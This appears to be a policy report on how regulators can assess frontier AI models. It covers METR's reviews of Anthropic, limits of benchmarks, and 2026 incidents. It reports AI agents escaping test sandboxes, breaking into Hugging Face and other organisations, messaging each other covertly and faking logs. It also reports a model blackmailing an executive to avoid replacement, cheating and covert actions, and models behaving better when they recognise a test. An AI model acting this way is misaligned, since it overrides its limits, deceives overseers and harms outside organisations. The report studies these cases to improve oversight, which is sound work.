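The private examples thus lowered METR's opinion of one safeguard without changing its overall verdict. This would still matter a lot to an approval regulator, which has to decide how long an approval lasts and what conditions to attach. An approval might reasonably extend to a somewhat more capable model if good monitoring kept the risk low, but it should expire when a more capable model arrives if the risk is low because the current one can't do much harm. A regulator that read only the public version could have approved the same model with the wrong conditions.

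There may be an innocent reason for withholding the examples. A detailed account of how monitoring failed could help an attacker, or a future model trained on it, avoid detection. But the omitted evidence was still unfavourable.

Jurkovic and colleagues point out that their review was lightweight. They worked only from the internal report and did not have the wider access Anthropic announced that month. They could find examples that Anthropic had removed from the public version, but not ones it had left out of both versions.

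Anthropic had the right to redact or block the review but did neither. After Anthropic commented on a draft, METR made minor changes to the wording and improved some of its methodology, but did not change any of its conclusions.

### Earlier disagreements over evidence

METR has reviewed Anthropic's work several times. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read unredacted drafts and internal documents, received written answers and interviewed staff. It agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Opus 4.6, METR read five passages that the public could not see and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, and recommended further analysis in places.

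METR's review, published in May, was less favourable (METR, 2026). Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development, relying partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the survey's sample was too small and its questions too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR further objected that AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree long before automating all of it.

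The miscount was small, but one answer matters more in a small survey, and a reader of the summary would have had little chance of noticing the error. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public sign since the model's release that the model had automated research in a key field. Some of this evidence came from the model's use after release, which a regulator can't observe when deciding whether to approve the release.

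None of these reviews found high risk. This could mean that Anthropic's models were safe enough, METR is too lenient, or both. The record can't settle this, because METR has not yet been tested by having to tell a company that its most valuable model is too dangerous to use.

### Just under two

The August report also estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and here the public and private versions differed more measurably. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. Anthropic told the public that the speed-up was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

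METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public statement's "less than two". The public statement was accurate as far as anyone knows, since 1.97 is less than two. But an official whose rules applied at a factor of two would have read the public version as a clear pass and the private one as a borderline case that needed a closer look.

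In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also considers it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

This review was part of a much larger exercise. According to Bot Mutiny, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. This amounted to only about half a year of one person's work, but METR could have done far less from outside.

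METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. On Anthropic's own capability index, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

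METR was more confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. With access to Anthropic's data, a small team could rule out an explanation that satellite images and cloud bills had left open. The team was still uncertain how much of the acceleration came from AI, because the company's own researchers were uncertain too.

### What Anthropic removed

The public can check very little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what was slowing the research down.

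METR could at least list the kinds of evidence it had seen and say that its conclusions depended on them. But it noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers had to trust METR's judgment on points where another expert might have disagreed. A regulator that received the full assessment would not have to rely on METR's judgment in this way.

Bot Mutiny also reports that METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between safety and making models more capable. Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. The check could have been the most useful part of the exercise for an approval regulator, because compute records are one of the few ways to notice a project that nobody has mentioned. Anthropic may have had a good reason for dropping it, but METR had no way to make the company continue.

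### Looking at several companies

METR has tried the same approach with Anthropic's competitors. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risk of AI agents operating inside a company without its permission or control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models, the text of their reasoning and other non-public information. METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. Companies can evidently allow much fuller publication, at least on some subjects.

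The exercise covered four weeks and looked at how the companies were using AI agents, whether or not the models were on sale. METR (2026) later described such periodic assessments as much more promising for assessing misalignment than the usual assessment of a single model when it goes on sale. METR found that agents were already doing significant engineering work inside these companies, so a regulator that waited for a release application would have missed much of the relevant activity.

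Periodic reviews leave gaps as well. Companies that agree to a review know when it will take place and could postpone an experiment they would rather not discuss. The four participants also volunteered, and a developer with more to hide would be less likely to do so.

METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent three weeks at OpenAI looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's internal agents. According to Bot Mutiny, they found vulnerabilities in the system as it existed up to and including 21 July. OpenAI's monitoring, like Anthropic's, was evidently weaker than outsiders might have assumed. OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected its live systems, but METR hasn't verified this. Confirming a fix requires a second visit, and evaluators who depend on a company's invitation can't be sure of getting one.

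### Who controls the evaluator

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the autumn assessment, although it did accept free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. Job prospects and social ties can also influence an evaluator. Bot Mutiny reports that one member of the METR team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees.

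*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to step aside, and that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. The criticism of METR's authority is correct and would apply to any evaluator that a company invites in. The criticism of its independence is harder to assess. METR has published several conclusions that were awkward for Anthropic, including its low opinion of the monitoring, so it is willing to criticise the company. But readers can't know whether it softened other criticisms, and METR acknowledges that objecting to redactions could affect its future access.

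The terms of access for outside evaluators have improved. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Under this arrangement, Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes and can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

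These terms are clearly better than those of the October review, which Anthropic could have blocked, and the November assessment, from which it could remove anything not already public. How narrow the categories are will depend partly on what Anthropic counts as information about model design, which could include much of the evidence on why its models are improving. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture. If one evaluator became too friendly with Anthropic, another might notice, provided both looked at some of the same evidence.

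A company can change even generous terms of access, and Britain's institute had already missed out on early access to Mythos 5.1. The position of the auditors that six companies have promised to hire under the White House accord is no more secure. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

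Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, thinks the discussion of auditors is premature given the state of the science. Auditors check claims against the facts, but in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) finds that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove. Cotra wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other scientists could then judge whether an evaluator had done good work, and companies would find it harder to get away with choosing a friendly one. The November assessment fell well short of that standard, although it was not METR that deleted the evidence.

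A government tester's funding doesn't depend on good relations with a developer, but the tester answers to superiors in government. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that officials at CAISI, by then often called CAISSI, had been informally asked to report to a White House office. The centre is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department, and PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), which carried the story, said the arrangement raised concerns about that independence.

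A president's staff might influence an agency's findings, or decide which ones to act on for political reasons, though it is normal for them to want to know what the agency has found. The administration had already restricted one company's models, so it had a stake in the results. Because its testing framework was unpublished, outsiders would struggle to notice if a finding had been changed at the White House. Cotra's remedy would help here too, since a published test result is harder for either a company or a government to alter quietly.

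## Experiments on what a test result reveals

An evaluator with full access and no ties to the developer can still misread a test result. The score may depend on how the evaluator set up the test, the model may behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested, or the test may contain mistakes or be too easy. Recent experiments suggest how large these errors can be.

### One model, two scores

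ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and then reach it. People can solve all the games. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November 2026, but only with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. With the standard setup it scored 70.3%.

The two setups use different harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the model each game and passes on its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both, using an earlier version of Astra. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. With the adapted one, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, and the software condenses long histories so that they still fit. ARC Prize tried several levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts:

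| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, adapted harness | Cost, standard harness | Cost, adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

More effort raised the score by 24 points with the standard harness but made almost no difference with the adapted one. It also cost less, because the model finished the games in fewer moves. An official therefore couldn't tell from the bill how much effort the tester had allowed.

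In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI says it was "puzzled" by the low scores of its own model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had already solved long-standing problems in mathematics. Turning on retained reasoning and condensed histories tripled the score. GPT-5.6 Sol then solved all six levels of a game in which no model on the public leaderboard had got past the first.

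The standard harness is better for comparing companies because it treats their models alike. For a dangerous ability, a regulator should care more about the best score a skilled user could get, which here comes from the adapted harness. OpenAI's announcement of the earlier Astra highlighted the higher figure, as EconoTimes reported in October. If the test had measured help with biological weapons, OpenAI would have had a reason to highlight the lower one.

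To interpret a score, a regulator needs to know which tools and memory the model had, how much effort and money the tester allowed, how many attempts the model got, and how the tester combined those attempts. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol four attempts at each of 116 physics questions. Its average score was 79%, but it got 91% of the questions right at least once.

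Extra attempts help mainly on tasks where a model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A regulator needs the results of each attempt to see this pattern, because an average of 50% could also come from a model with an even chance of success on every task.

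The scoring rules can change too. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) says that ARC Prize revised five metrics after launch. A regulator comparing two reports should therefore check that both used the same version of the rules.

### Models that recognise a test

A regulator can fix the harness, the effort and the number of attempts in advance, but it has less control over whether the model recognises the test. Needham and colleagues measured how well models can do this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to judge which were which. Given a random example of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test example as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the human comparison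 group reached 92%.

This shows that models can often identify a test when asked, but not that they do so unprompted or that doing so changes their behavior. Some of the test material came from public benchmarks, whose questions can look like exam questions to anyone.

An Anthropic experiment from the same year, *Agentic Misalignment*, comes closer to measuring a change in behaviour. Claude Opus 4 worked as an email agent at a fictional company, where it learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. The researchers asked the model to consider, before acting, whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it stated that the situation was a test.

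Suppose that recognition caused the whole difference, and that a model recognises nine tests out of ten. The regulator would then see blackmail in about 11% of runs (0.9 × 6.5% + 0.1 × 55.1%), but the model would resort to it about 55% of the time if it took the situation to be real. Even with every transcript, the regulator could therefore underestimate the rate by a factor of five.

But nobody assigned those beliefs at random. The model may have been more likely to mention a test in runs where it was already inclined to behave well, and what it writes about its beliefs may not be what drives its actions. The scenario was also contrived, so 55% isn't an estimate of how often Claude would blackmail people in ordinary use.

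In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, examined whether awareness of being tested changes how models behave. They trained OpenAI's o3 not to take covert actions, such as lying about its work or secretly breaking rules. Across 26 tests, the rate of such actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But making models more aware of being tested reduced covert actions, and making them less aware increased them, so the researchers couldn't rule out that part of the improvement came from the model recognizing the tests.

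Most of these measurements rely on the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Counting the runs in which a model mentions a test will miss those in which it notices the test but writes nothing about it, and may include passing remarks that had no effect on what the model did. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic instead weakened patterns inside the model that the company associated with recognising tests. Misbehaviour increased in some cases, though altering a model's internals can also disturb other things.

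Written reasoning has nonetheless been useful. In 2025 METR used an AI system to review GPT-5's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped establish that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and found many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about the model, which made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading. A regulator can't count on being able to keep using a model's reasoning this way, since OpenAI has said that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor.

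At least one evaluator has been unable to reach a verdict because a model recognised that it was being tested. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, Apollo Research found no serious misbehaviour in its preliminary tests, but the model often wrote that it was being tested. Apollo decided that it couldn't learn much about the model's alignment without many more experiments, and it gave no formal assessment. Disclosure wasn't the problem, because Apollo had seen all the results of its own tests.

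Records of real use would help, because they show how a model behaves outside staged situations. Developers hold these records and could compare them with similar test transcripts. The comparison would be weakest for the most serious dangers, which should be rare or absent in ordinary use.

### Mistakes in the answer key

Even a model that takes every test at face value can get the wrong score. For *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), specialists in theoretical physics supplied 50 unpublished research calculations with answers that a computer could check. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. With web access, GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 per calculation.

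Astra's score looked lower at first because the researchers had marked several other answers wrong. When they went back to the experts who had set the problems, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answers turned out to be right. These experts were among the best qualified people in the world to write the answer key, and they found the mistakes only because a model's answers differed from theirs.

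The study has other sources of error, most of which Chandra and colleagues point out. Two of the questions did not specify a convention, so the marking scheme had to accept more than one answer. Each model attempted the full set only once in each condition. The open-weight model GLM 5.3 solved 21 problems with web access and 26 without it, largely because it made a sign error early in a series of linked problems and carried it through the rest. With only 50 problems, 49 correct answers are compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 89% to almost 100% on problems of this kind.

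Ansari and colleagues found much larger errors when physicists audited six established benchmarks. For three of them, the physicists examined 152 cases that the original grading had counted as failures by GPT-5.6 Sol, and attributed four to mistakes by the model. In the other 148, either the question or its reference answer was faulty, or the grading software had rejected a correct answer. In one case, the software rejected the model's answer for the tension in a rope, P/(3√6), even though it equals the reference answer, √6P/18.

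Corrected scores also need careful reading. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47% to 79% because the audit cut the number of questions from 202 to 116. The number of correct answers fell slightly, from about 96 to about 91. Removing the questions may be justified, since the experts judged them to be flawed. But the experts had looked only at questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time, so flawed questions that it happened to pass stayed in.

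The evidence from two other benchmarks is stronger. On CMT-Benchmark, a set of condensed-matter problems, the experts kept 49 of 50 questions and repaired 29 of them, and the score rose from 61% to 87%. On CritPt, GPT-5.6 Sol had a published score of 32% on 70 research-level challenges. The auditors worked out their own answers to 56 of these and scored the model at 83% on them before changing any questions. Even if the model had failed the other 14, its score on the full set would have been 66%, about twice the published figure.

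Mistakes like these matter more as models improve. If 5% of a test's reference answers are wrong, a perfect model scores about 95% and one that errs 1% of the time scores about 94%. Most of the remaining "failures" are then caused by errors in the test. In the physics audits, the mistakes mostly made models look weaker than they were. Underestimating a model is the more dangerous error when a regulator is testing for an ability such as designing a pathogen.

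### Tests that models have outgrown

A test can also be accurate but too easy. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, expresses a model's ability as a task length. METR pays skilled people to do a set of mostly software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the model on each task six times and fits a curve for how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time.

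To find that point, METR needs tasks that the model fails. In May 2026 it began warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. METR (2026) had explained in March that it had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and that the resulting uncertainty was often a factor of two in both directions. A model with a measured horizon of 16 hours could therefore have a true horizon anywhere from eight to 32 hours. If a law required extra safeguards at 20 hours, the regulator couldn't tell whether the model had reached that threshold.

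Statisticians have found further problems with the scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculated that plausible errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but would change how fast they double by less than 10%.

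So regulators can be more confident about how fast this ability is growing than about its current level. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a twofold error in the current level amounts to less than four months of progress. An approval could allow for that with a safety margin or an early expiry date.

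This rapid progress also makes new tests obsolete quickly. Kinniment and colleagues added harder tasks with checkable answers, on which public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours. If METR made its longest tasks four times as long, its tests would stay useful for about seven more months. METR would also have to find skilled people willing to spend weeks on a single task to measure how long it takes.

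METR has also added tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's researchers scored new AI evaluations designed by models and considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that the two models at the top of Epoch AI's benchmark index still fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. A high score on checkable tasks can thus overstate how well a model would do a job. Because a faulty answer key has the opposite effect, understating what a model can do on the test, a regulator can't correct for both with a single adjustment.

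METR relied partly on the developer when it reviewed Claude Mythos 5.2, as it had with Mythos 5. METR (2026) judged the model to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks, based mainly on a questionnaire, an interview with an Anthropic researcher and the model's strong performance on one task.

### What the developer doesn't know either

Some of these gaps exist because the developer knows something that the regulator doesn't. In others, nobody knows.

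| What the regulator doesn't know | Does the developer know? | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Which settings bring out the model's best performance | Usually, though sometimes only later | Disclosure |
| How many attempts and versions lie behind a score | Yes, if it kept records | Disclosure |
| Whether the model wrote that it was being tested | Yes, if it searched the transcripts | Disclosure |
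| How the model acts when it doesn't suspect a test | Partly, from records of real use | Disclosure and better methods |
| Which reference answers are wrong | Usually not | Independent experts |
| The limits of a model that passes every test | No | Harder tests |
| What score would make a catastrophe likely | No | Research |

More disclosure helps a regulator only when the developer knows the answer. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic was limited both by redactions and by uncertainty about what the evidence meant. A right of access would have given a regulator the evidence that Anthropic redacted, but not a firm interpretation of it, because neither METR nor Anthropic's own researchers had reached one.

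Publishing questions, answers and transcripts can still help uncover problems that nobody knows about, because more people can then look for mistakes. Yale's physicists found errors that the benchmarks' makers had missed. But this takes expert work, and a regulator that demands more documents without having experts to check them will gain little.

A developer may also choose not to search its transcripts for signs that a model recognised a test. It then has nothing to report, so a disclosure rule reveals nothing unless it also requires the search.

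### Liver damage and catastrophe

Carpenter and Ezell use liver damage as their example of a side effect, and it is much easier to interpret than a score on an AI test. Doctors can detect it with a blood test, often before the patient feels ill, and they know roughly what outcomes to expect from the readings. If a drug raises a patient's levels of certain liver enzymes above three times the normal limit and bilirubin, a pigment that the liver removes, above twice the limit, with no other explanation, the patient has about a one in ten chance of dying or needing a transplant. Two patients with such readings in a drug's trial can be enough to prevent its approval.

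The statistics are fairly simple too. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none develops liver failure, the regulator can be 95% confident that the true rate among similar patients is below one in 1,000. Trial participants are often healthier than later patients, and some side effects are too rare for any trial to find. But a patient's liver reacts to the drug the same way in or out of a trial, and every patient who took the drug took the same molecule.

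Three thousand test runs without a dangerous act don't support the same conclusion about an AI model as three thousand patients without serious harm would about a drug. The model may have recognised the tests, and a customer may use it with a different harness. Carpenter and Ezell argue that a regulator can pool the experiences of thousands of patients only because both the product and the experiences are comparable. They also mention what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that the worst harm in the record is the worst that could occur. Cancer specialists have a subfield devoted to the heart damage that their drugs cause. Nobody has comparable experience of AI catastrophes, so no evaluator can say how many points on a biology test correspond to a one-in-ten chance of disaster.

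## Incidents and how officials learned of them

In 2026, AI models broke into the computer systems of several real organisations during testing. The developers later published accounts, with dates, of who noticed the break-ins, whom they told and how long it took.

### Eight weeks at OpenAI

In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran its models as agents, which carry out long tasks using software tools, in isolated environments without open internet access. To measure their full abilities, it left out some of the safeguards that its public products have. The agents escaped these environments and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test.

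The dates come from OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | What happened | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | By this date, agents in training have reached the internet without permission | Around then, one OpenAI team sees agents leaving each other messages and going online |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detects agents scanning OpenAI's research network | Security staff trace this to ExploitGym, and the on-call team lets the test continue |
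| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal software server | OpenAI's security staff and, a day later, the maker of the server's software |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI restarts its hacking tests, and agents get online again | Apparently nobody |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face's security team, by 16 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in | The public and law enforcement agencies, though not whose model did it |
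| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate agents on its own network | OpenAI's security staff |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | Everyone |

According to these accounts, law enforcement agencies were the first officials to learn of the break-in, and the victim, Hugging Face, told them. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Three days later, the two companies found that they were investigating the same stolen credentials and that the address of an OpenAI server appeared in Hugging Face's evidence.

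OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that even the leaders handling the 5 July compromise did not know how significant the agents' messages were, although another team had seen some in May. If a regulator had asked those leaders that week whether agents were secretly cooperating, they could have given the wrong answer in good faith.

Test scores would not have helped either, because most of the agents had already cheated to get the answer their task required, and breaking into Hugging Face did not improve their scores. A rule requiring approval before public release would not have covered the model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI never intended to release it (OpenAI, 2026).

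### What the law required OpenAI to report

California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but a state official said at a hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold". According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the law covers a limited set of incidents outside evaluations, such as injuries, deaths and dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model. A California State Assembly analysis lists amendments that narrowed some categories to incidents that actually cause harm.

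Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The state would find this hard to check, because it has no independent list of incidents to compare with the reports it receives.

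OpenAI also notified the European Commission's AI Office. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI's incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

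Two features of the law make that plausible. First, the Act defines a serious incident by its harm. The definition quoted by DLA Piper (2025) covers death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights obligations. On that wording alone, a developer could argue that a break-in with no lasting damage doesn't count. Second, the Act may not cover models that nobody sells. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial product, took part in the July break-in alongside the unreleased model. If the unreleased model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument for not reporting the break-in.

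After OpenAI's announcement, California's attorney general opened an investigation, and members of Congress demanded records, with little success. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine its models' behaviour, but Mission Local reports that it limited their review to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. They also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. The review therefore left out the May warnings and the decision to let the test continue, which a regulator would particularly want to understand.

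The reviewers found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, so a regulator that obtains a developer's records can't assume they are accurate just because no employee altered them.

### Break-ins that the victims had not noticed

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff began the search on 23 July and stopped all hacking tests the same day. By the next day they had found the first three break-ins by Claude models, the earliest from April. Anthropic notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July.

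The models had been working in test environments built by Irregular, an outside company. Anthropic had told them in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude got into a database containing several hundred rows of an organisation's live data.

Anthropic reached two of the three organisations. Neither had noticed the break-in, so without the search neither could have reported it to officials. The fourth break-in had gone unnoticed since January.

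Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it said that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because Claude seemed to believe that its targets were simulated. After further tests, Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to dismiss evidence that the targets were real. It regretted relying so much on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. An official who had read only the July account might have required better network controls but no changes to the models. Regulators therefore need a later report on the causes of an incident as well as a fast report that it happened.

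Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw similar behaviour in Mythos 5 runs that were part of a larger exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models, and agents took unsanctioned actions in ten of them. The behaviour began on 25 July. On 28 July the institute's security monitoring detected unusual data leaving its systems, and staff stopped the tests within about an hour.

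In this case, officials learned about the problem within days because they were running the test themselves. They were also partly lucky, since they had no system for monitoring the agents in real time and the alert came from general security software. The institute is now checking its past evaluations for cases it missed.

### Why nobody can calculate how many incidents go unseen

These cases prove that serious events can go unseen inside a frontier developer for weeks or months but, like the drug and chemical cases, they don't show how often this happens. To estimate the total number of incidents, a regulator would have to divide the known number by the share of incidents that people notice, and nobody knows that share.

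Estimating the total number of break-ins from victims' reports requires knowing how often victims notice them. Hugging Face noticed its break-in, but the two organisations that Anthropic reached did not. Each reported break-in represents three in total if victims typically notice one in three, but 30 if they notice one in 30. Three cases that were not chosen at random can't show which rate is closer to the truth.

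Anthropic's search comes closer to giving a rate. The three incidents it found in July involved six of 141,006 test runs, or about one run in 23,500. But that rate covers only one kind of event in one company's hacking tests, and the search missed the January incident.

In the later search of 481 million transcripts, software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found nothing else as serious, which is good evidence that Anthropic's files contain few similar break-ins, though a search designed around known cases might miss a different kind of incident.

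The known incidents are also unrepresentative. They came to light because they affected an outsider, set off a security alert or prompted another company to search its files. If a developer gets a worrying result in a biology test and leaves it out of its report, the omission has no outside victim and sets off no alarm. The known incidents therefore provide almost no information about how often developers report selectively.

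### GovAI's proposals

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 2026) examines why existing rules did not bring such incidents to light. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, points out that the public learned about them from developers, a breached company, government evaluators and independent researchers. It makes seven proposals, each of which would address a problem that has already come up:

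| Proposal | Relevant case |
|---|---|
| Make near misses reportable | OpenAI's agents reached the internet in May, weeks before the break-in |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | The break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic happened during tests |
| Require independent investigations of serious cases | OpenAI limited what METR and Redwood could examine |
| Make it easier to identify who is responsible for an agent | Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it |
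| Specify which data developers must keep | Anthropic found its January incident in stored transcripts |
| Try out legal protection for firms that report early and candidly | The EPA's partial amnesty brought in more than 10,000 chemical studies |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that firms follow them, and share the lessons | OpenAI restarted its hacking tests two days after discovering the 5 July compromise |

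The proposal on near misses would probably have made the most difference in OpenAI's case. OpenAI publicly disclosed the break-in one day after connecting it with its models, so a duty to report it within SB 53's limit of 15 days would not have informed officials any sooner. But if OpenAI had been required to report near misses within 15 days of someone at the company noticing them, a report on the May observation would have been due by about 10 June, a month before the break-in. A report on the 27 June alert would have been due on 12 July, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face's systems.

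This depends on the team that saw the messages in May recognising them as a near miss. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines near misses as events that could have caused harm but did not. That could cover a great many events inside a company whose agents regularly look for shortcuts. A regulator would have to specify which ones matter, for example any unauthorised internet access by a model with its safeguards switched off. Otherwise it might overlook an important report among thousands of trivial ones.

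### The evidence behind the Fable and Mythos restrictions

Officials acted much faster in June 2026, when the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models three days after their launch. The evidence reportedly came from another company and reached the White House partly by chance.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June with safeguards against its use in cyberattacks. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else, according to two people quoted by Fortune (2026). The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day.

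The next day, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The Decoder reports that the letter arrived at 5:20 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had shut Fable down by 10 p.m.

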